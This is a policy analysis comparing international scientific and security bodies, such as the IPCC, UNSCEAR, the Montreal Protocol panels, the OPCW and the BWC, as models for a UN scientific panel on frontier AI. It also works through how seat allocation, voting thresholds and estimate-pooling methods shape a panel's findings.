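The expert panel oversees the scientific process and selects each assessment's authors from nominees, but does not usually write the findings itself. At most a fifth of the places go to people nominated by organisations rather than governments. Regional balance therefore matters from the start, in choosing who will write and what kinds of knowledge count. IPBES accepts Indigenous and local knowledge as well as scientific papers, and its experts later widened its core concept from "ecosystem services" to "nature's contributions to people". On the UN Panel, by contrast, the same 40 members set up the working groups and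 write the text.

Governments also help decide the scope of an IPBES report and approve its summary. Pouget and colleagues describe the approval as typically less detailed than at the IPCC, although IPBES's rules also call for line-by-line discussion and consensus. IPBES forms a team for each subject and dissolves it afterwards, rather than keeping permanent working groups. This structure would suit frontier AI, where next year's concerns may not have been identified yet.

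The first global assessment by the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) took about three years, which is faster than an IPCC cycle but still too slow for frontier AI. Published in 2019, the assessment warned that around a million species faced extinction, and governments drew on it when they negotiated new biodiversity targets in 2022.

Governments and environmental treaty bodies can ask IPBES to study a particular subject, but its founders ruled out new research. If evidence is missing, IPBES can identify the gap and encourage others to fund the work. The Commission on Frontier AI that Ho and colleagues proposed would have done much the same with its research agendas.

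### Selected states on radiation

The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) is the oldest of the four and has the fewest members. The General Assembly created it in December 1955, when fallout from nuclear weapons tests was frightening people far from the test sites. The Assembly chose 15 states, and each appointed a scientist, with advisers, to represent it. The 15 included the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, the only countries that had tested nuclear weapons by then.

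The Assembly has since enlarged the committee four times:

- to 20 states in 1973
- to 21 in 1986, when China joined
- to 27 in 2011
- to 31 in 2021, with Algeria, Iran, Norway and the United Arab Emirates

The balance was still uneven after 66 years of growth. Eleven of the 31 states belong to the Western group, eight to Asia-Pacific, five to Eastern Europe, four to Latin America and the Caribbean, and three to Africa (Algeria, Egypt and Sudan). The Western group's share, 35 per cent, is well over twice its share of UN member states. The founding members were chosen for expertise, and the resulting imbalance proved hard to correct because no state gives up its seat and the Assembly can only add more. The Safety Report, whose advisers still come largely from the countries that Britain invited to Bletchley, could prove similarly hard to rebalance.

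UNSCEAR's scientists meet every year, usually in Vienna, and agree on their reports by consensus. The General Assembly receives the reports but does not edit them. States have a say because they pick their own representatives, but the debate takes place among specialists. Other organisations turn the findings into recommendations and safety standards, so the committee never has to tell governments what to do. Its early reports on fallout gave diplomats a common account of the danger before the partial ban on nuclear testing in 1963.

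The committee works from published research and also collects data from governments, for instance through surveys of how much radiation patients and workers receive. It can start assessing a new event quickly but still take years to finish. It published its main report on the March 2011 Fukushima accident in 2014.

Two features of radiation made the committee's work easier than it would be for AI. First, scientists measure doses in common units, so they can compare results from different countries. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI risks are far more varied and less standardised, and that even a leading catalogue of them has many overlapping entries. Second, fallout crosses borders, so even if a country told the committee nothing about its tests, its neighbours could measure the fallout in their rainwater. A model that misbehaves on a company's own servers leaves no such trace outside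 the company.

### Questions from the parties on ozone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a binding treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Article 6 requires the parties to review their controls at least every four years and to convene expert panels for each review. The panels have one year to report.

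One of the three panels, made up of atmospheric scientists, assesses the state of the ozone layer, and another studies the effects of ozone depletion on health and the environment. The third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, assesses which substitutes work, what they cost and how soon factories could switch. Its committees specialise in subjects such as foams and refrigeration.

Governments nominate many of the technology panel's experts and confirm its senior members, who serve in a personal capacity. The panel aims to draw about half of its members from developing countries. Many members work in the industries concerned, where the expertise is, and they must declare their interests. The experts write their reports by consensus and must reflect minority views, and governments do not approve the wording. Governments negotiate their response afterwards in a separate decision,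 so a country that dislikes a finding can oppose the policy without changing the report.

Between the regular reviews, the parties send the panels specific questions with a deadline. For years, countries that wanted to keep using the pesticide methyl bromide had to apply for an exemption. A committee of the technology panel examined each application and recommended an amount before the parties decided. Every three years, the parties also ask the panel how much money developing countries will need to comply.

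In the most instructive case, scientists who monitor the atmosphere reported in 2018 that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. Later that year the parties to the Montreal Protocol asked its panels about possible causes. The technology panel reviewed records of past production and use, and replied in 2019 that old equipment was unlikely to explain the rise and that someone had probably started making the chemical again for insulating foam. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. By 2021 scientists reported that emissions had fallen sharply.

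The panel had produced new analysis on an assigned question within a year, but it had not discovered the problem or done any laboratory tests. Both the discovery and the confirmation came from air samples that outside researchers had collected for other purposes and with other funding.

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund helps developing countries pay for the switch away from ozone-depleting substances. Its Executive Committee has 14 members, seven from developing and seven from developed countries. The committee tries to decide by consensus, and if it has to vote, both groups must be in favour. This balance applies to spending decisions, not to the experts' findings. The arrangement deserves more attention from people who design AI bodies, because countries without AI companies may care more about which tests get funded than about the wording of a summary.

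### Four models for a fast and secretive industry

| Body | Who picks the experts | Regional balance | Who approves the text | Time needed | Use by governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Bureau, from nominations | 51% of authors from developing countries or economies in transition | Governments, line by line for the summary | 5–7 years a cycle | Climate talks and the global stocktake |
| IPBES | Expert panel that governments elect | Five panel seats for each UN region | Governments, for the summary | About 3 years for the global assessment | Biodiversity targets |
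| UNSCEAR | Each of 31 selected states | No equal shares; 11 Western states and 3 African | The committee's scientists | Often several years a subject | Basis for safety standards |
| Montreal Protocol technology panel | Parties and the panel's own leaders | Aim of about half from developing countries | The panel itself | Up to 4 years for full reviews, about a year or less for many requests | Phase-outs, exemptions and funding |

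The IPCC is too slow to be a good model for assessing frontier AI. Every AI system covered in its report would be obsolete by the time delegates approved the summary. Its political weight is valuable, however, and a slower UN report on AI and society might reasonably copy the IPCC, as Pouget and colleagues suggested. IPBES would be a somewhat better model for such a report, because it can form a team when a subject comes up and has experience with evidence not published in journals.

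Relying on published research is a bigger problem in AI than in any of these fields. Climate scientists publish most of what they know, and thousands of them work at universities and public institutes. In AI, companies hold much of the newest evidence, and a panel limited to journals would miss it, as Pouget and colleagues warned. A panel could set rules for admitting other material, as IPBES and UNSCEAR have done, but it would still depend on companies to provide that material.

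None of the four fully solves the problem of commercial secrecy. The technology panel comes closest, because its members include people from industry who can tell when a company's claim about costs or substitutes is implausible. This worked partly because companies had different interests, so a firm with a substitute to sell had reason to contradict a rival who said none existed. AI developers might similarly correct one another about whether a safeguard is feasible. They would be less useful on how strict a test should be, because they all gain from an easy one.

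The small number of developers also makes the ozone treaty the more relevant precedent. A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, had about a quarter of the market. There were few enough producers for governments to deal with, and the treaty requires each country to report every year how much it makes, imports and exports. No treaty obliges a government to report on the AI systems its companies train. DuPont could also switch from CFCs to other products, as it promised to do in 1988. A frontier model has no obvious substitute that would let its developer give it up as easily.

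The Montreal Protocol's technology panel comes closest to commissioned assessment. The parties ask a specific question, the experts do the analysis needed to answer it by a deadline, and the parties must then meet and make a decision. For an AI version, the General Assembly would need to fund tests and secure access to unreleased models, both of which the ozone experts needed less. The AI version would also have to work without a treaty for now. The ozone panels' answers get acted on because the panels report to governments that have already agreed to control the chemicals and can tighten the limits.

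American participation may be easier to secure for this design than for the others. Trump's January memorandum names the IPCC and IPBES but not UNSCEAR or the Montreal Protocol. The omission is weak evidence, especially as the memorandum describes the review of international bodies as continuing. Still, the two he omitted do narrower technical work, and governments do not negotiate their experts' reports line by line.

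## Precedents in international security bodies

A nerve agent in a state laboratory is much harder to study from outside than a banned refrigerant, which anyone with the right instruments can detect in the air. A precise report about a nerve agent could also help an attacker. Governments have nevertheless set up bodies, or tried to, on chemical weapons, biological weapons, cyber security and nuclear war. In each field, some of the governments that know most about the danger also have the most to hide, much like the companies that build frontier AI.

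### Chemical weapons: advisers and inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. It bans chemical weapons outright, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, inspects military sites and chemical plants to check that states comply. A Scientific Advisory Board of 25 experts advises the OPCW's Director-General on developments in science.

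Member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can nominate candidates for its Scientific Advisory Board. The Director-General appoints members for their expertise, and they serve in a personal capacity. No region has a fixed number of seats. The treaty does fix regional shares on the Executive Council, where 41 governments make decisions. The Western group has ten seats, Africa and Asia have nine each, Latin America and the Caribbean has seven, and Eastern Europe has five, while one seat alternates between Asia and Latin America. In each region, some seats normally go to the states with the largest chemical industries, for a total of 16. A similar rule for an AI body would in effect reserve places for the United States and China and still leave most seats to countries without a frontier developer.

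The Board reports to a conference that reviews the treaty every five years, and the Director-General can put questions to it between reviews. For a narrow subject, the Director-General can set up a temporary working group that includes outside specialists.

One of these groups studied AI. It followed a conference that Morocco and the OPCW hosted in Rabat in October 2024. Participants there stressed that AI's benefits should reach all regions (OPCW, 2025). The Board recommended the working group, and the group's mandate began on 1 January 2025 (OPCW, 2025). The AiXist Consortium (2025), an advocacy group, puts the number of experts at 15. A presentation by the OPCW (2026) lists four subgroups, with leaders from Australia, Austria, South Africa and South Korea. Under its terms of reference, the group's task was to identify what AI lets people do that they could not do before. The group also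 looked at risks and signs of misuse.

The experts held their second meeting in Shanghai, at an AI centre that China runs for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2025). China is outside the network of AI safety institutes, but it was willing to host work on a narrow subject under a treaty it had long accepted. The group's final report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out in March 2026, 15 months after the mandate began. That is much faster than a climate assessment and almost as fast as the ozone treaty's technology panel.

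#### What happens to the secrets

The Board needs little confidential information, because it works largely from published science and publishes its own reports. The inspectors need much more. Governments give the OPCW data about chemical plants, including commercial information, and inspectors see more on site. The OPCW sorts confidential material into three classes, each with its own handling rules, and its staff sign secrecy agreements.

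The treaty also lets a government limit what inspectors learn. In the most intrusive type of inspection, the host may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and restrict sample analysis to checking whether particular chemicals are present. AI assessors could similarly use a test that shows only whether a company's model crossed an agreed threshold, though they would learn less about why it did.

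The OPCW has also divided its findings between a public summary and a classified report. After the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in the English town of Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to check its identification of the nerve agent. The OPCW published a short summary that confirmed the British finding without naming the chemical. It put the name and structure in a classified report that every member state, including Russia, could read. Such wide access makes it hard for a government to claim that others are hiding the evidence, but 193 governments may be too many to trust with instructions for defeating an AI safeguard.

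Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can vote when they cannot reach consensus. In June 2018, they voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. Members of the biological weapons treaty cannot override an objection by voting.

### Biological weapons: waiting for a science body

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 has a small support unit in Geneva but no inspectors and no scientific board. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added verification, until the talks collapsed in 2001. Scientists have since pressed for a more modest reform, a body that would tell member states what new research means for the treaty.

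In April 2016 several science academies, working with what is now the InterAcademy Partnership, convened people from 13 countries to discuss how a scientific advisory body for the Biological Weapons Convention might work. The convention's members took up the idea in 2022, creating a working group, open to every member state, to recommend a scientific mechanism and measures on six other subjects. In February 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership held a trial in Trieste, Italy, where 38 experts from 32 countries spent two days on what AI could mean for biological security and wrote a report as if the body already existed. The trial showed that a mixed group of scientists can do the work quickly. But no government had to accept the group's conclusions, and it takes longer to agree on the rules for a body that governments would have to take seriously.

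#### A small group or one open to all

A small committee can choose its members for their knowledge and finish a text. A group open to every state gives small countries a way in, and its findings are harder to dismiss. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair circulated that October, combined the two:

- The five-yearly review conference would choose broad themes by consensus, and the annual meeting of member states could assign specific topics within them.
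- A Review Group, to which every state could nominate one expert, would write a general review.
- A Reporting Committee of 25 experts would use the review to prepare findings and recommendations.
- Temporary working groups of up to 15 people could study a narrow question in depth.

Members would serve as individuals, as they do on the chemical weapons board, and could come from universities, companies and military organisations. Both standing groups would adopt their texts by consensus but include "different and any minority views". Members would therefore only have to agree that the text describes their disagreement fairly. The UN Panel's preliminary report on AI did not record differing or minority views.

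At the February 2026 session, some governments called for the experts to issue consensus reports, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), part of a series of daily reports by the independent analyst Richard Guthrie. Many of the delegates who wanted consensus could accept a report that sets out who holds which view. The chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, was among those who recognised that a scientific judgement differs from a political one.

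Delegates also disagreed about who could create a temporary working group. If only a review conference could, it might take five years to convene experts on a new danger. The 2025 draft would have allowed member states to approve a group in writing, with silence counting as consent. This would have been much faster, but a single objection would still have blocked the group.

#### Regional seats

The draft requires an "equitable geographical distribution" on the 25-member committee but sets no quotas. The International Science Council (2025) also asked for broad geographic diversity without quotas, alongside recognised expertise and independence.

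In August 2026, Niger proposed firmer wording, under which the selection of experts should *reflect* equitable geographical *representation*, so that balance would be a result and not only an aim. Many delegations supported this and only the United States did not agree, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Delegates later agreed on three paragraphs about the committee's composition, but some of the mechanism's other rules remained open.

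Equal shares for each group, as on the biodiversity platform's expert panel, would be awkward for the BWC, whose members do not organise themselves into the five UN regional groups. The UN disarmament office's *BWC Meetings* page lists an Eastern European group, a Western group and a large group of non-aligned and other states. Russia left the Eastern European group in 2022 and declared itself a "Group of One". With equal shares, Russia alone would get as many seats as most of Africa, Asia and Latin America together. Delegates could use the UN groups instead, but the example shows how much a quota depends on who defines the regions.

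#### How consensus has delayed it

Member states hoped the working group would finish by the end of 2025. CBW Events recorded that in December the group had agreed on only about half of its draft report. *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that two months later, in the group's fourth year, the Russian delegation called the discussion a "first reading" of the text, which visibly frustrated the chair.

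By the end of August 2026 delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text. But every agreed paragraph is provisional until the whole report passes, so one unresolved sentence about trade could undo the paragraphs on science. The science mechanism is part of a package that also includes a second mechanism, for international cooperation and assistance, and old disputes over sanctions and export controls. Importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them biological materials or equipment, and exporting countries want to keep the decision to themselves. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the NTI, an American non-profit organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction, reports progress on the science mechanism in August but deep disagreement over these transfers.

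Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the draft. In August the United States also objected to several passages, including one that would let donors other than member states pay for assistance. Wealth also affected how fully delegations could take part. Sponsors paid for 33 experts from developing countries to attend, but when the chair divided the remaining disputes among parallel small groups, some delegations had only one person available and could not follow them all.

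At the opening of the August session, Meyer pointed to reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. A working science body could have assessed those reports. The group that is supposed to design such a body has its last session from 7 to 11 December 2026. If it succeeds, a review conference in 2027 could create the body, which would probably deliver its first report in 2028 at the earliest. Italy's ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding".

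### Cyber security: from 15 experts to every state

Governments have discussed cyber security at the UN since 1998. For most of that time they worked through small groups of governmental experts, officials who met in private and answered to their governments. The permanent members of the Security Council always had a seat, and the UN divided the other seats among the regions. The groups grew from 15 members to 25, and from 2019 all UN member states could join a separate, open-ended working group.

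| Years | Forum | Members | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | Expert group | 15 | No agreement |
| 2009–10 | Expert group | 15 | Short report on threats and next steps |
| 2012–13 | Expert group | 15 | International law applies to states' conduct in cyberspace |
| 2014–15 | Expert group | 20 | Eleven voluntary norms |
| 2016–17 | Expert group | 25 | No agreement |
| 2019–21 | Expert group | 25 | Fuller guidance on the norms; mention of international humanitarian law |
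| 2019–21 | Open working group | All states | Support for the norms; no mention of humanitarian law |
| 2021–25 | Open working group | All states | Directory of national contacts; permanent mechanism |

The small groups produced the most substantial texts. Under the 2015 norms, for example, states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure or attack the teams that respond to cyber emergencies. But two of the six groups still failed to agree. The 2017 group broke down because a few powerful members disputed how the right of self-defence and the laws of war apply to cyber operations.

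After that failure, the General Assembly set up two forums at once, another expert group backed by the United States and an open-ended working group backed by Russia. UNIDIR's *Unpacking United Nations OEWG on ICT* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, traces how the two later merged into a single process.

Both open groups reached consensus, which the smaller ones had often found difficult. They gave every state a say in rules that 20 governments had written, and they added practical measures such as the directory, which lets officials reach their counterparts abroad during an incident. But their wider membership made it harder to agree on legal detail. In 2021 the 25 experts noted that humanitarian law applies to cyber operations in armed conflict, while the open group's report, adopted two months earlier, left the subject out. States that feared legitimising cyber war could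 block it there.

The second open group agreed in July 2025 on a permanent successor, known for short as the Global Mechanism, which deals with digital technologies and international security. Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* dates the General Assembly resolution that established it to December 2025. According to Global Partners Digital (2026), a digital rights group that has asked what was given up to reach consensus, the mechanism works in five-year cycles, with two week-long sessions a year and a review conference at the end of each cycle. One of its two thematic groups addresses specific security challenges and the other addresses capacity building. Neither is devoted to international law, the subject on which the earlier groups disagreed most.

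States have still struggled to reach decisions since the forum became permanent. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments* reports that at the organisational session in March 2026, they could not agree on an agenda or on who should help lead the thematic groups. The first full session still went ahead from 20 to 24 July. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements there, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by NAMIB, a Russian information security association. The chair, Egriselda López, had co-chaired the Global Dialogue on AI two weeks earlier. Both forums are open to every state, and neither can bind them.

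The members of these cyber forums negotiate about how states should behave. They do not assess evidence as a scientific panel does, for example by examining a hacked network or judging how likely a type of attack is, and they have no body of scientists to ask.

### Nuclear war: a panel that nuclear powers opposed

The General Assembly created a panel of scientists to study the effects of nuclear war. Ireland and New Zealand proposed it in 2024, when the last UN study of the subject was 35 years old. In the Assembly's disarmament committee, 144 states voted in favour, and France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024). China voted in favour, while the United States, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan abstained. The United States later voted against appointing the members of the AI panel.

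The full UN General Assembly adopted the resolution, *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024), on 24 December 2024 by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions, according to the official record. The smaller majority may only reflect lower attendance on Christmas Eve.

The official vote record does not include the three governments' reasons for objecting, which are easier to infer than to document. All three rely on nuclear deterrence. Besides ordering a study, the UN General Assembly used the resolution to call disarmament the most effective guarantee against nuclear war and to ask all states to renew their commitment to it. A government could therefore oppose the resolution's politics without disputing the science. It might also expect campaigners to use the findings against its arsenal. But China also has nuclear weapons and did not vote against the panel, so having them does not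 by itself explain the three objections.

Pugwash's *Statement in support of the scientific study* (2024) best answers a more reasonable objection, that everyone already knows a nuclear war would be catastrophic. Pugwash, an international movement of scientists against nuclear weapons, points out that researchers have published many papers since the 1980s that nobody has reviewed together, that computer models have improved, and that governments have developed low-yield weapons that make new regional scenarios more likely. A government in Africa or South America can know that a large war would be terrible without knowing how much food it would lose after a small one on another continent.

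The panel has 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The UN invited applications in February 2025, and states and scientific institutions could nominate candidates. UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* lists seven fields of expertise, from radiation and climate science to agriculture and economics. Guterres appointed the members on 17 July 2025, and the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto Kramis chairs the panel. The resolution let Guterres appoint the members himself, so the states that had voted against the panel had no vote on who joined it. For the AI panel, he could only recommend a list of members to the Assembly.

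The nuclear panel is due to report to the Assembly in 2027. Its members can do a lot without state secrets, because the effects of blast, radiation and smoke follow from physics, but their results will depend on assumptions about how many weapons are used, where they fall and how much burns. A nuclear power that refuses to discuss its war plans can later dismiss the chosen scenario as unrealistic. An AI company that withholds its test results could likewise dismiss a panel's estimate.

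### Who could order new technical work

| Body | Who does the work | How members agree | New technical work | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW and its Scientific Advisory Board | 25 advisers; separate inspectors and laboratories | Advisers report to the Director-General; states can vote | Yes, through the OPCW | AI group's report out since March |
| BWC science mechanism | Proposed: one expert per state and a committee of 25 | Consensus, with minority views recorded | No research budget in the 2025 draft | Not yet created; last negotiating session in December |
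| UN cyber mechanism | Delegates of all states | Consensus | None | First full session held in July |
| UN nuclear war panel | 21 scientists | Panel members agree on the report | Possibly modelling, if someone pays | Report due in 2027 |

The OPCW is the only one of these bodies with the staff and equipment to answer a new technical question itself. It can send inspectors, have samples analysed by laboratories that have passed its tests, and use its own technology centre. The AiXist Consortium also lists an OPCW research challenge that funds work on AI. When the Scientific Advisory Board identifies a gap in knowledge, the rest of the organisation may be able to fill it.

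The BWC mechanism would review research that others have done. Under the 2025 draft, member states would pay for meetings, travel and three extra staff, but the draft provides no laboratory or money for experiments. If the Reporting Committee found a gap in the existing research, it could recommend a temporary working group, which would study the same incomplete evidence in more depth.

The nuclear panel has more freedom because the Assembly asked it to "examine" the effects of a nuclear war, a wider task than synthesising existing research. Its members could therefore ask climate modellers to run a new scenario if an institute or donor covered the cost. Modellers need no government's permission to simulate smoke in the atmosphere, whereas the OPCW's inspectors need access to other people's property. They have that access because states accepted inspections when they joined the treaty.

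## How seats and decision rules shape a finding

In the resolution behind the UN Panel, the UN General Assembly (2025) asked for "geographical and gender balance" among the Panel's 40 members. It did not say how many seats each region should get, or how many members must support a finding before the Panel can publish it. Both choices can change what a panel reports.

### Sharing out 40 seats

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists every member's country. The table sorts the members by UN regional group and compares the result with three possible formulas. It counts Türkiye and the United States in the Western group, as the UN does for elections.

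| Group | Actual seats | By number of states | By population | By computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and Others | 15 | 6 | 5 | 30 to 34 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 11 | 23 | 6 to 10 |
| Africa | 8 | 11 | 8 | 0 to 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 to 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 to 4 |

The Western group has two and a half times as many seats as it would if seats were allotted by number of states, and three times as many as it would if they were allotted by population. Asia-Pacific has close to its share by number of states but less than half its share by population. Africa has three seats fewer than its share by number of states and exactly its share by population, so it is under-represented only by the first measure.

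The population column uses rounded estimates for 2026. Eastern Europe, the smallest group, has an exact share of 1.59 seats, and Africa has 7.61. Rounding every share to the nearest whole number would give 41 seats instead of 40, so Eastern Europe's share is rounded down to 1 because its fraction is 0.02 smaller than Africa's.

Each formula also produces results that many governments would find absurd. If every state counts equally, Tuvalu has the same claim to a seat as India. Allocating seats by population would give India and China seven each, while most countries would wait a very long time for one. The actual panel follows neither formula closely. It has one member from India and one from Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has fewer than 50,000 people.

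The computing-power column uses the shares in the preliminary report from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China. If seats were allocated in proportion, the United States would have 30 and China six, compared with two each now, and everyone else would share the remaining four. The report does not break down the other 10 per cent by region, so the table gives ranges.

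There is a case for giving more seats to countries that build frontier AI, since they have many of the experts and would have to act on the findings. But the allocation depends on how capability is measured. The same report counts 59 notable AI models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world. Allocating seats in proportion to models would give the United States 22, China 13 and everyone else five. China would get more than twice as many seats as it would if machines were counted instead. On either measure, the countries whose companies the Panel most needs to examine would hold nearly all the seats.

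A June draft from the United Nations (2025) included the limit of two members per country, but the United Nations (2025) draft of 17 July limited only the number of members with the same affiliation. Ten Americans from ten universities could have joined under the July draft. The final resolution limits membership both by nationality and by affiliation. It also directs the Secretary-General to consider candidates from countries at "varying levels of technological development". Regional groups reflect these levels poorly, since Japan and Pakistan are in the same group.

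### How many members can stop a text

Suppose a panel has *n* members and at least *k* must agree before a text passes. If *b* members refuse, *n* − *b* are left. The text fails once that number drops below *k*, so the smallest group that can block it has *n* − *k* + 1 members. The next table applies this formula to 40 members and the Panel's actual number of members from each region.

| Members who must agree | Members who can block | Regional groups large enough to block alone |
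|---|---|---|
| 21 (simple majority) | 20 | None |
| 27 (two-thirds) | 14 | Western |
| 36 (nine-tenths) | 5 | Western, Asia-Pacific and African |
| 40 (unanimity) | 1 | All five |

These figures assume that the threshold applies to all 40 members, so an abstention has the same effect as a refusal. The last column also assumes that everyone in a regional group acts together. Members serve in a personal capacity and have no duty to act with their group, so the column shows what a bloc could do if one formed.

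At a threshold of 36, the Western group could block a text with either the 15 seats it has now or the six it would get by number of states. Under a simple majority, the nine-seat difference matters a great deal, because the group would need only six allies to pass a text if it had 15 seats, but 15 allies if it had six. Governments therefore can't judge how much a change in seats matters until they settle the threshold.

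The nationality cap allows each country two members, so two American or two Chinese members could block a text only if at least 39 members had to agree. If seats were allocated by computing power, the 30 Americans could pass a text by themselves under a two-thirds rule, while China's six members could block one only if the threshold was 35 or higher.

The Panel has not published a threshold for agreement. In its preliminary report, members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings", where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous". That rules out unanimity, the bottom row of the table, but broad agreement could mean anything from a comfortable majority to 39 members.

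### What a high threshold does to a number

A rule close to consensus may produce weaker warnings, but by the same arithmetic it may also produce weaker reassurances. Suppose a panel of 40 has to state the probability of some catastrophe over the next decade. Ten members think it is 1 per cent, 20 think it is 5 per cent, and ten think it is 20 per cent. Each member votes for any statement they believe and against any they don't.

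With a threshold of 21 members, the panel can say that the probability is at least 5 per cent, because 30 members believe that, and at most 5 per cent, because a different group of 30 believes that. Its finding is therefore 5 per cent. With a threshold of 36, neither statement has enough support, and the panel can agree only that the probability is between 1 and 20 per cent.

The stricter rule has made the finding vaguer in both directions, so a minister who wants to do nothing can quote the 1 per cent figure and a campaigner can quote the 20 per cent. Members who think such a wide range would embarrass them may leave out the number. The UN Panel gave no probability for loss of control or for a deliberate pandemic, though thin evidence is enough to explain the omission.

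Under the stricter rule, a single seat can change the finding. Suppose instead that five members of the invented panel say 1 per cent and the other 35 say at least 5 per cent. The statement "at least 5 per cent" gets 35 votes and fails. If someone who says 5 per cent replaces one of the five, it passes. The panel's agreed minimum rises from 1 to 5 per cent, although 39 of the 40 members are the same.

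The example leaves out bargaining and argument. Some real members would accept a sentence they half believe if they got another they care about more in return, and argument might persuade the five sceptics or the other 35.

### Requiring two majorities

A panel can protect a minority without giving every member a veto. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, for example, has a committee of seven developing and seven developed countries. When the committee cannot reach consensus, a decision needs support from two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of each group.

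When all 14 countries vote, a decision needs ten votes to reach two-thirds, including at least four from the seven donors and four from the seven recipients. Ten votes split six to four between the groups are enough, but a seven-to-three split fails, so the donors can't outvote the recipients. Any five countries, or any four from the same group, can block a decision, but no country can do so alone.

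A similar rule could be applied to the UN Panel by treating the 15 Western members as one group and the other 25 as a second. Suppose a text needed 21 votes overall, including at least eight from the first group and 13 from the second. This would protect both groups more than a simple majority does, and the Western group would gain more. Eight Western members could block a text, whereas under a simple majority all 15 together could not. The other group would need 13 members to block one, down from 20.

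A double majority is probably unsuited to scientific findings. Requiring both donors and recipients to consent makes sense for spending, but the chance that an AI agent escapes its developer's control does not depend on anyone's consent. The rule would be easier to defend for choosing which assessments to commission, since members can reasonably want different questions answered first.

### Combining estimates without a vote

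A panel can also avoid a vote by asking each expert for a probability and combining the answers. One common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 20 per cent becomes odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The panel multiplies the odds from all *n* experts together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back into a probability.

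Suppose three invented experts give probabilities of 1, 5 and 20 per cent. Their odds are 1/99, 1/19 and 1/4. The product is about 0.000133 and its cube root is about 0.051, which converts to a probability of about 4.9 per cent. Adding two more experts who both say 1 per cent lowers the pooled estimate to about 2.6 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind and no new evidence has appeared.

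| Invented estimates | Geometric mean of odds | Ordinary average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5% and 20% | 4.9% | 8.7% | 5% |
| 1%, 5% and 20%, plus two more at 1% | 2.6% | 5.6% | 1% |
| 1%, 5% and 20%, plus two more at 20% | 8.8% | 13.2% | 20% |

The first method gives a risk of 2.6 or 8.8 per cent, depending on who gets the two extra seats. The choice of method has a comparable effect, since the original three experts can report 4.9 or 8.7 per cent without changing their answers. A panel that published only its pooled figure would hide from its readers how it chose its members and its method.

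When experts estimate catastrophic risks, one very confident sceptic can pull the geometric mean down a long way, because it works on ratios. If a fourth expert joins the original three and says one in a million, the pooled estimate drops from 4.9 per cent to about 0.3 per cent, while the ordinary average falls only from 8.7 to 6.5 per cent. An estimate of exactly zero brings the geometric mean to zero, which in effect gives each expert a veto. A panel using this method would need a rule for extreme answers before it collected any estimates.

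It could also keep the number of seats each region holds from affecting the result, by pooling estimates within each region first and then giving every region equal weight. If the three experts who say 1 per cent all come from one region and the other two each come from a different one, the result goes back to 4.9 per cent. But this shifts the influence to whoever draws the regions, since splitting a region in two would double the weight of its experts.

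### Why different mistakes are valuable

So far, extra seats have only pushed the answer up or down. The better argument for a diverse panel is that it can improve accuracy. Averaging experts' answers partly cancels their errors if they make different mistakes, but not if they all make the same one.

The size of this effect depends on how far their errors go together. Suppose each expert's estimate is the truth plus an error. The errors have the same typical size, they average zero, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of *r*. If *r* is 0, one expert's mistake tells us nothing about another's. If *r* is 1, everyone makes the same mistake. If the variance of one expert's error is *v*, the variance of the average of *n* experts is

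*v* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

For fully independent experts it would be *v* divided by their number. Setting the two equal shows that the panel is worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent experts.

Nobody has measured *r* for the UN Panel, so the values here are illustrations. At *r* = 0.2, a modest correlation, 40 members are equivalent to about 4.5 independent judgements, compared with about 13.6 at *r* = 0.05. Doubling the panel to 80 members at *r* = 0.2 would raise the figure only to about 4.8, and no further increase in size could raise it above five, because the limit is 1/*r*. Fifteen people at *r* = 0.05 would be equivalent to about 8.8 independent judgements, almost twice as many as 40 people at *r* = 0.2.

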